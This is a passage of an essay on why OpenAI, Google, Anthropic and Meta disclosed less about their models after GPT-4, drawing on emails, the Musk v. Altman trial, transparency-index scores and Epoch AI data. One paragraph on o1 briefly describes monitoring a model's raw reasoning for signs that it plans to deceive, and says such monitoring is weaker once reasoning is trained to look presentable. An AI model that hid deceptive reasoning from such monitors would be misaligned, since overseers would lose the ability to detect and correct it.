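The essay's main concern, as Sutskever summarised it, was that if OpenAI open-sourced everything, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could build an unsafe AI before anyone built a safe one. This could happen if AI improved very suddenly, which researchers call a hard takeoff, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. Sutskever did not dispute this, and wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from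 AI after it was built, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup."

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange on 5 March to rebut Musk's lawsuit. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had accused the company of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation from Sutskever with an ellipsis. The ellipsis replaced a parenthesis in which he called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI also posted copies of the emails, from which VentureBeat quoted the omitted words.

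The parenthesis gives openness a competitive purpose, which is to attract researchers who could otherwise work at Google. Once OpenAI had closed, competitors could use openness to recruit its researchers. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) reports that in March 2023 Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source AI.

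Competition was part of the plan before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, in the email that opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", an odd model for an open laboratory because the original project was highly secret. Altman wanted the technology to belong to the world, but the world can own a technology, or at least benefit from it, without its makers publishing how it works. Sutskever drew that distinction seven months later.

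The January email is strong evidence of what Sutskever thought in 2016. He was writing privately to colleagues, eight years before the lawsuit, and had no obvious reason to misstate his views. It is weaker evidence of what the others thought. Musk agreed in one word, and Altman and Brockman received the email but may not have agreed with it.

### Evidence from Musk's lawsuit

The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the company's charitable mission, and Microsoft of helping them. Openness was a secondary issue, but several witnesses and lawyers discussed it.

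Musk testified that he had wanted "an open-source nonprofit", the opposite of Google, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury in his opening statement that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that the company would open-source everything. Financial Express' *‘We could all die as a result of AI’* reports that Savitt later confronted Musk with the 2016 email and his reply, "Yup". In the same exchange, Musk said Altman had assured him, around the time Microsoft obtained its exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020, that OpenAI would keep to its original open-source, non-profit goals. The email is better evidence than the assurance, which rests on Musk's memory of a conversation.

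Savitt also asked Musk whether his own company, xAI, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its model Grok. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that Musk answered, "No, but it will." This damaged Musk's claim to champion openness, but it has no bearing on why OpenAI turned to closed development.

KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse summarised the closing argument that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy gave to the jury on 14 May. By this account, Altman had said that in 2022 OpenAI publicly removed the open-source mission from its "certification", apparently its certificate of incorporation, to avoid speeding up its competitors' progress. If that is right, OpenAI formally dropped the goal in the year it trained GPT-4, before Altman or Sutskever said in public that openness had been a mistake.

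The summary does not show whether Altman meant that OpenAI wanted to keep its lead or that it feared a race. It is also a reporter's paraphrase of a lawyer's description of what Altman had said, and the judge had told the jury that lawyers' statements are not facts.

In the same account, KTVU reported that Brockman answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether OpenAI had open-sourced any technology while Musk was there. But OpenAI had released Gym, a toolkit for testing learning algorithms, as open-source software in 2016, two years before Musk left. Either the reporter misheard the exchange or Brockman's answer was wrong, so such reports need care.

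Testimony from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, supports the view that concern about a race to AGI was sincere. He described a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained that he was leaving to develop AGI elsewhere. Achiam thought Musk wanted to build it very fast because he feared someone else would do it first, and told him that this seemed unsafe. Musk called him a jackass. Achiam said that Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI, later gave him a golden trophy of a jackass, inscribed with a message urging him never to stop being "a jackass for safety".

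Achiam told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, so he had a reason to help the company. But the argument he described took place in front of the whole staff, so other people could have contradicted his account. The story shows that some OpenAI employees worried about racing two months before the company published its Charter and years before it had a product to sell. It does not show that this worry still guided the company's leaders in 2023.

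Musk's lawyers, for their part, had Brockman's private journal. In August 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Brockman wrote in it about what would take him to a billion dollars. Musk's lawyer said that by the time of the trial, Brockman's stake could be worth more than $30 billion if OpenAI went public. The journal is good evidence that Brockman had money in mind, but he was writing about the company's structure, more than five years before GPT-4. His wish to become rich does not show why OpenAI withheld any particular fact about a model.

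Other evidence depended more on whom the jury believed. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts how Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty with testimony from Sutskever, the former chief technology officer Mira Murati and the former board member Helen Toner. Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy. Musk, for his part, owned a competing company and was asking for as much as $134 billion, so either man's unsupported memory is weak evidence on a disputed point.

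Documents from the time are more reliable, but the parties choose which ones to emphasise. In a later post about the dispute, OpenAI published a timeline dominated by Musk's demands for majority equity and absolute control in 2017. The emails and journal entries that drew most attention at the trial also date from 2015 to 2018, so they can show what the founders intended then. Explaining why OpenAI left the training compute out of the GPT-4 report would require messages from the people who made that decision in 2022 or 2023.

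The verdict also did not settle whether OpenAI had promised to be open, or why it stopped. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). An antitrust claim remained unresolved. The jury answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits and did not decide the accusations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

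### A change of mind or an early plan

The 2016 email casts doubt on the statement "we were wrong." Sutskever told The Verge in 2023 that nobody should open-source extremely powerful AI, which is nearly the same argument he accepted in 2016. If he had believed it all along, his view had changed little. Altman and Brockman had received the email, and OpenAI publicly forecast in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less. On this reading, the founders always expected to stop sharing their work, shared it while that helped them hire, and stopped when they no longer needed to. They then called openness a mistake in 2023 because that was simpler than explaining that it had been temporary.

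There is also a good case that the founders changed their minds. OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 gave no hint that sharing would end, and Sutskever's email responded to an outside essay criticizing it. The essay may have persuaded him within weeks. In that case, the founders were mistaken in December and had begun to correct themselves by January, but took years to say so plainly.

Their plans changed further after early 2017, when OpenAI says it realised that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year. A company that had to repay investors could not give its results away as easily as a non-profit with modest costs. Willison shows that the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings also changed gradually. In 2021 OpenAI stopped saying that it wanted to help the world build safe AI and said that its goal was to develop and deploy the technology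 itself. A company following a fixed plan would have had less reason to keep revising its purpose, but such wording is weak evidence of motive. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI added "safely" to its mission in 2022 and removed it when it restructured as a for-profit company.

The evidence best fits the view that OpenAI's founders decided early to keep very powerful AI closed, and later closed GPT-4 for a different reason. In a 2016 email, Sutskever tied secrecy to the approach of dangerous AI. In March 2023 he said the main reason was competition, and not yet danger. The email shows that his concern about safety was genuine and predated OpenAI's products, but by his own account, competition made the company secretive before safety became the main reason.

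Sutskever did not put safety first when he ranked the reasons for OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, though he had every opportunity to. His ranking is hard to reconcile with the argument, which a defender of OpenAI could make, that GPT-4 was a reasonable place to start being less open. That argument is a fair reading of his 2016 email, in which he wrote of starting to be less open as AI got closer. Altman had also written in February 2023 that the company was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI.

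### Hidden reasoning and a return to open weights

OpenAI again cited competition as a reason for secrecy in September 2024, when it released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The model writes out its reasoning as text, but OpenAI showed users only a summary. The company said it had weighed the user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning.

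Monitoring is a real safety purpose, because a developer can search a model's reasoning for signs that it is planning to deceive someone. This works best if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning presentable, but the reasoning may then contain things that a company would not want customers to read. The competitive purpose is just as clear, because a rival can train its own model on another model's displayed reasoning, a technique known as distillation. Musk conceded at the 2026 trial that xAI had "partly" distilled other companies' models to build Grok, as Financial Express reported. OpenAI could have monitored the reasoning whether or not users saw it, so monitoring alone explains the secrecy less well than the two purposes together.

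In January 2025 Altman seemed to reverse the footnote of 2023. Answering questions on Reddit, he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy, though not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), he said in February that OpenAI's mission was leaning more towards individual empowerment, which would probably require more openness.

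The timing suggests a competitive reason. Less than two weeks before the Reddit remark, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1 on many tests, and let anyone download the weights. Developers who could get a strong model for free had less reason to pay OpenAI. Altman may also have sincerely concluded that the company had become too closed.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Sutskever, who had left the company the year before, had predicted that everyone would soon see open-sourcing as unwise. That had not happened even at OpenAI, though the release was compatible with his view that openness is good below a certain level of capability. OpenAI kept its strongest models closed. Before releasing the weights, it fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous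 as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and reported that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. This testing suggests that the company had some concern about misuse.

OpenAI again withheld the training data, but it published the models' design and their sizes, about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. It had refused to give such details for GPT-4. It described the larger model as close in reasoning to o4-mini, a much newer product than GPT-4. By 2025 such facts were less useful to competitors and less likely to draw new companies into a race, so both original reasons for secrecy had weakened. But since OpenAI published them for a strong model, it is hard to argue that a parameter count was ever dangerous in itself.

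## How far disclosure fell across the industry

Disclosure fell at Google and Meta as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had published much of the research behind modern language models, but in early 2023 it began holding papers back. It also left the sizes of its next two flagship models out of their technical reports. Meta still described its methods in detail that year, but by 2025 it too disclosed much less.

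### Google before and after ChatGPT

In 2022 Google usually told other researchers how it had built a language model but did not let the public use it. In its April 2022 paper on PaLM, its largest language model at the time, Google gave the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the number of chips, but outsiders could not use the model that year. A year later, OpenAI let the public use GPT-4 but did not tell other researchers how it had built the model.

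In *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the two senior Google researchers how competitors had got ahead of a company that had so many of the ideas first. Dean said chatbots got too many facts wrong by the standards of a search engine, which should ideally be right every time, and could also say offensive things. He added that Google had not appreciated how useful people would find them for tasks they wouldn't give a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet. By this account, Google held its chatbots back mostly because it thought they were not good enough. Dean mentioned safety, but not the fear of starting a race, which Anthropic's founders later gave as their reason for keeping Claude private.

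DeepMind, a separate lab under the same parent company, Alphabet, may have had that fear. The online post *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* praises the lab for giving little publicity to results such as AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. The writer suspected that DeepMind was deliberately avoiding making AGI research look attractive, even though this somewhat weakened its own position. But the lab may simply have had more ordinary reasons for publicising a game-playing program less.

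ChatGPT put Google under pressure to release something. At the start of February 2023, a Google spokesperson said the company was still testing its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe". In the same week, CNBC reported on an internal memo in which one of Google's AI teams was asked to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023).

Google also began allowing researchers to release AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google acted partly out of concern that its own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. The concern was reasonable, because the GPT models are Transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The story comes from The Washington Post, which relied on unnamed people familiar with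 the meeting where Google announced the change.

If the report is right, the rule gives Google a commercial head start and is hard to explain as a safety measure. A technique that could help criminals does not become safer once Google has put it into a product, and a company worried about a race would not make publication depend on a product launch. Dean told Patel that Google had often followed the same order with its Pixel phones, selling a new camera technique first and publishing the paper afterwards.

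In April 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google's Brain team and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI. Two years later the combined lab, Google DeepMind, tightened its publication rules again. TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition* reports that some papers had to wait six months and that researchers needed several approvals to publish. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, also says the aim was to keep a competitive edge, but both articles repeat the same Financial Times report, so neither confirms the other.

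People at Google have confirmed that it shares less of its research than it used to. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind acknowledged a change in its policy but pointed out that it still shares a lot of research. Shazeer, who helped invent the Transformer, told Patel that "these days we do publish a little less". Dean added that Google might not publish what it considers "super critical", and that it sometimes describes a technique only lightly once it is in a product. In January 2026, Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that there was "so much commercial pressure" that researchers could no longer share some things as openly, which he called a shame but understandable. Fortune (2026) reported that by August some DeepMind researchers thought work on Google's Gemini models was displacing open-ended science.

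### Model reports from Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google's technical reports became less informative over the same period. In May 2023, Google published a long report on PaLM 2 but said it was withholding further details of the model's size and architecture. It disclosed that the largest PaLM 2 was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM and had used more training compute. OpenAI had also used a relative scale when it plotted GPT-4's compute two months earlier. In December, Google gave parameter counts for only the two smallest versions of Gemini, which it designed to run on phones.

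Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 in July 2023. The card described the training data in broad categories but omitted the model's size and training compute, in line with Anthropic's policy on capabilities research. Much of the card reports tests for bias, truthfulness and harmful answers.

Meta was the exception. In February 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4 came out, it published a paper on its first Llama models with enough detail for a well-equipped team to build similar ones. When it released Llama 2 in July, it let almost anyone download the weights and again gave the models' sizes, the amount of training data and the computing time.

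| Model and date of report | Parameters | Amount of training data | Data sources | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion tokens | Six kinds, with the share of each | 6,144 chips |
| Llama, February 2023 | Up to 65 billion | Up to 1.4 trillion tokens | Seven sources, with the share of each | 2,048 chips |
| PaLM 2, May 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Broad categories | Type of chip only |
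| Claude 2, July 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Broad categories | Withheld |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Up to 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens | "Publicly available" data | 3.3 million chip-hours |
| Gemini, December 2023 | Two smallest versions only | Withheld | Broad categories | Types of chip only |

Even Meta stopped naming its data sources between the first Llama paper in February 2023 and the Llama 2 paper in July. The first paper had listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, and a group of authors sued Meta over it in July. Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper by then, but Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI had already shown that a developer that was open about its data could be sued. Legal risk explains this omission better than competition does, because Meta kept publishing the numbers that would help a competitor and dropped the information that could help a plaintiff.

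Meta lost less business by being open about everything else than OpenAI would have. It earned its money from advertising and did not sell access to Llama through its own API, so a competitor that copied the model took few customers from Meta.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored developers on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build AI products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) lists 100 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, each worth one point. In the first two editions, 32 indicators covered the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and compute. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 35 covered how people get and use it.

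Two members of the team score each indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgements (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Each company can then challenge its scores or disclose more, which raised the average total by almost ten points in 2025.

GPT-4's score for data size shows how strict the scoring is. A developer earns the point by disclosing the size of its training data, even to one significant figure, such as "4 trillion tokens". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the score sheet for GPT-4, gives a zero and quotes OpenAI's sentence about competition and safety. It quotes the same sentence, in whole or in part, for ten more zeros, including those for data sources, training compute, the number of chips and energy use.

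OpenAI earned points for explaining how it had filtered erotic text from the data and for naming Microsoft Azure as the owner of the hardware. In total, it earned two of the ten points for data and one of the seven for compute. The GPT-3 paper would easily have earned the point for data size.

### The scores from 2023 to 2025

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
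| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who supplied the information | The researchers, from public sources | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

(In one passage Wan and colleagues give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the changes they report from year to year match the figures in the table.)

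The average score rose in 2024 partly because the researchers asked developers for information. For the first edition, they had searched for public information themselves. For the second, they contacted 19 developers, and 14 submitted reports, as *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) explains. Through these reports, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, though OpenAI's score rose by only one point.

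The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summed it up as "AI companies grew less transparent this year", but the researchers had changed the test. They kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. They also made several harder to satisfy. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying its model generates text, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The mix of companies changed too, and two of the four newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14 each.

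Companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This directly lowers scores, because a company can disclose information that outsiders cannot find. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as the others. Anthropic commented on its scores in 2025 but did not write a report, so its five-point drop may mean very little. OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote reports, so a missing report does not explain their drops.

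Individual disclosures are better evidence than the totals because changes in scoring don't affect the comparison. OpenAI disclosed who supplied the computers for GPT-4 but not who supplied them for o3, the model the researchers scored in 2025. For o3, it also gave much less detail about how it catches people who break its usage rules. AI21 Labs, a smaller Israeli company, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and withheld it a year later.

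Meta's case is less clear. In 2024 it reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but in 2025 it gave only the type of chip used for Llama 4, not the number. Wan and colleagues list this as a step backwards. But Meta also reported that training took 7.38 million chip-hours, which is more useful than the number of chips for estimating training compute.

Even so, Meta became less transparent overall, losing points in all three parts of the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company released no technical report for Llama 4. The model's weights were still free to download, which made Meta's approach nearly the reverse of OpenAI's in 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3's methods but kept the weights.

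The index cannot measure the turn to closed development because its first edition appeared seven months after GPT-4. The best evidence for the earlier period comes from comparing the reports on successive models, such as PaLM with PaLM 2 or GPT-3 with GPT-4. The index also weights every indicator equally, so a company gains as much by publishing a change log as by publishing its training compute.

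IBM scored 95 in 2025, the index's highest total ever, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM said the model it submitted cost about $10 million in total, which is little by the standards of frontier labs, and it sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most compute. Labs would do this whether they were protecting a lead or worried about a race at the frontier.

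### Methods and safety findings

A single total hides the difference between telling competitors how to build a model and telling the public what is wrong with it. The 2025 scores for each topic separate the two. The figures are percentages of the points available:

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer obtained its data | 8 | 25 | 33 | 33 | 31 |
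| Size and contents of the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Compute | 0 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 26 |
| Basic facts about the model | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 38 |
| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 37 |

OpenAI and Anthropic said almost nothing about data and compute but scored well above average on risks and safeguards. They were two of only four companies, out of 13, that tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch, and two of only three that reported how well their safeguards worked. Meta showed nearly the opposite pattern, disclosing more about its model than about the model's dangers.

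Google was reticent about both technical detail and safety reporting. It was late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments to release such documents. Across the industry, companies on average disclosed about as little on risks as on where their data came from, so safety reporting did not simply replace technical detail.

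Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing a model's risks could expose a company to lawsuits from people the model has harmed, whereas test scores help to sell the model, and 12 of the 13 companies published those. OpenAI's and Anthropic's candour about risks is therefore some evidence of concern, although it also reassures business customers and regulators. But neither company released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests, and no company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

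Safety disclosure has since grown in one respect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle dangerous abilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, complained that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The companies were facing legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so the frameworks are weaker evidence of their motives than voluntary ones would be.

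OpenAI and Anthropic began by keeping different things secret, but by 2025 their disclosures were nearly the same. They received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI disclosed.

### The reasons companies gave the index

Some companies told the researchers why they had withheld information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary and was withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The answer did not mention safety, although in 2023 the company had said it did not want to speed up progress. A stock reply to a long questionnaire may not give the company's full reasoning, and lawyers are more comfortable with "proprietary" than with talk of an arms race.

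Google gave more specific reasons. It said that details of its training data could help people plant harmful material in that data, which is a security risk. It also said that exact training compute figures could give competitors an idea of its approach and, combined with other details, could help "bad actors" reverse-engineer the model and perhaps find security weaknesses. The concern about competitors is much easier to believe, since a FLOP count is of little use to an attacker.

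## Whether secrecy slowed rivals and what it cost outsiders

Both of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-4's methods depend on secrecy making a model harder to copy. If rivals would have caught up no sooner with the full methods, secrecy neither protected OpenAI's income nor slowed a race, and outsiders lost information for no benefit. Another company's model took about a year to overtake GPT-4. Secrecy may have caused that delay, but it may also be the time anyone would have needed to buy the chips, train a model of that size and prepare it for customers.

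### GPT-4's year in the lead

Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI models, tracks the leader with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. Few models have taken all the same tests, so Epoch fits one statistical model to every score at once. In outline, a model of capability C should score

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

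on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit the scores. Some scores come from developers, who may report only their good results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards.

By this measure GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its launch on 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch appears to take the second date from the model's version name; Anthropic released Opus a few days later. Google might dispute the length of the lead, because it reported in December 2023 that its largest Gemini model beat GPT-4 on most tests, but the public could not use that model until February 2024.

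Seventeen models led the index between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days. These leads may have been short because rivals learned to catch up faster, but companies also release new models more often now. Three of the five longest leads after GPT-4's ended when one OpenAI model overtook another. As a company, OpenAI was ahead for more than six months from September 2024, when o1-mini took the lead. Epoch also treats any increase in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

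### How outsiders estimated GPT-4's training compute

In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's specifications, which OpenAI did not confirm. It reported that the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters and was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. GPT-4 reportedly used about 280 billion parameters per token. OpenAI had supposedly trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, running some 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at about a third of their full speed.

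Anyone could check these figures against each other. The 6 × N × D rule, applied to the parameters in use for each token, gives

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the hardware gives

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The match makes the report more credible, but both sets of inputs come from the same unconfirmed source, and someone carefully making up the figures would also have made them agree. By 2026 some writers no longer expressed doubt. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, for example, scaling01 (2026) gives 1.8 trillion parameters as fact.

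Epoch AI estimates from the hardware and the length of the training run that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and labels the estimate "low-precision". Inflection, a competing start-up, said that its Inflection-2.5 model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, so it must have thought it knew the figure OpenAI was keeping secret. If Inflection-2.5 used 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch assumes, GPT-4 used about 2.5 × 10²⁵.

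Outsiders can also estimate compute from test scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to models with known compute and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would have worked less well in March 2023, when no developer had disclosed a model of GPT-4's size. Still, OpenAI made GPT-4's compute easier to estimate by publishing many of its test scores.

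GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By about mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models above that threshold, from OpenAI and 11 other developers, and could not rule out another 22. It had good information for only nine of the 33 and called ten of its estimates speculative. The count shows that secrecy did not stop other developers from reaching GPT-4's scale for long, but a company can reach that scale without knowing how OpenAI did it.

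### How far open models trail

Models with downloadable weights matter most for the misuse argument, but they were slow to reach GPT-4's level. SemiAnalysis calls Llama 2, released in mid-2023, the first open model to approach the frontier, but compares it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. TIME, citing a 2024 Epoch report, said the first open model to match the original GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4.

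Epoch later estimated much shorter lags. On its index, the best open models trailed the frontier by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores and refits the index. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of these trials. This test is lenient, and if Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the 2026 lag grows from four months to six. The leniency probably helps explain how the lag could average three months over a period in which open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

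The measured lag of open models also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

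By most of these estimates, the lag is shorter than it was after GPT-4, although the largest labs now disclose less about their methods. Secrecy did not stop others from following, but it may have kept the lag from shrinking further.

### Other ways that methods spread

Staff carry knowledge between companies, and California law makes it hard for an employer to stop them from joining a competitor. A researcher who leaves cannot lawfully take files but remembers which experiments failed. Anthropic, the first company to overtake GPT-4, was founded by people who had helped build GPT-3 and left OpenAI before it trained GPT-4, so they already knew a good deal about OpenAI's earlier methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an opinion essay, says knowledge also spreads through gossip between researchers and reconstruction from public information. It cites a small academic team that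 came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Rivals may also find a method independently. If GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, OpenAI used a design that Google researchers had described in papers years earlier. Meta matched GPT-4 without this design. Its Llama 3.1 405B is an ordinary Transformer that uses all its parameters for every token, and Epoch estimates that it took about 1.8 times as much compute to train as GPT-4. A company that lacked OpenAI's methods could therefore compensate with more chips.

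The essay also suggests a "four-minute mile" effect, named after the running barrier that others soon broke once one man had shown it was possible. After OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could be trained to reason at length, several labs produced reasoning models within months, some with far less compute. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, but selling the model still revealed that the approach worked.

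Rivals can also train their own models on a product's answers, a practice called distillation. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. Smaller distilled models perform worse. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold but does not make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

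OpenAI kept GPT-4's methods secret in 2023, but this gave little protection against distillation because customers could still collect the model's answers. Anthropic had almost complete protection in 2022 because it had not yet released Claude to the public.

### Separating secrecy from cost

A company that wants to match a rival's model has to decide to compete, obtain chips, work out a method, run the training, and then fine-tune and test the result. Secrecy about methods mainly makes working out the method take longer, though it may also make investors hesitate. If the leak is right, GPT-4's main training run took about three months, and OpenAI launched the model about seven months after training ended. A rival that received the full recipe on launch day, already had the chips and worked at the same pace would have been ready in January 2024, less than two months before Claude 3 Opus came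 out.

By this calculation, secrecy could have made little difference, but the calculation is easy to dispute. Google and Anthropic were already working on large models in March 2023, and a company in a hurry could have spent less than seven months on preparation. With OpenAI's recipe, the two companies might have caught up by the autumn. But a rival without enough chips would have needed longer even with the recipe.

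Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the value of proprietary methods directly. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log(compute) + period + company + remainder,

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The period term captures progress that everyone shares. The company term is the "secret sauce", or how much better a company's models do than their compute and release date would predict.

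Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. Company methods mattered more for smaller models, where some developers would have needed up to 61 times more compute to match others' results. If that is right, keeping methods secret helps a company selling cheap models more than one trying to build the best model, and OpenAI's secrecy probably did little to protect GPT-4's lead.

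The result for the best models is less solid than it looks. The top model of the study's first period, which ran to September 2023, is Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 was already out by then and rates far higher on Epoch's index, so it seems to be missing from the comparison. Mertens and colleagues also say that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and the top model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but Epoch's estimates for the two differ by a factor of only about 80. By the study's own slope, 80-fold growth would explain about half as much improvement as 5,000-fold growth. Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5 is a rough guess from benchmark scores because OpenAI has not disclosed the real one, and this secrecy about compute makes it harder to find out whether secrecy about methods works.

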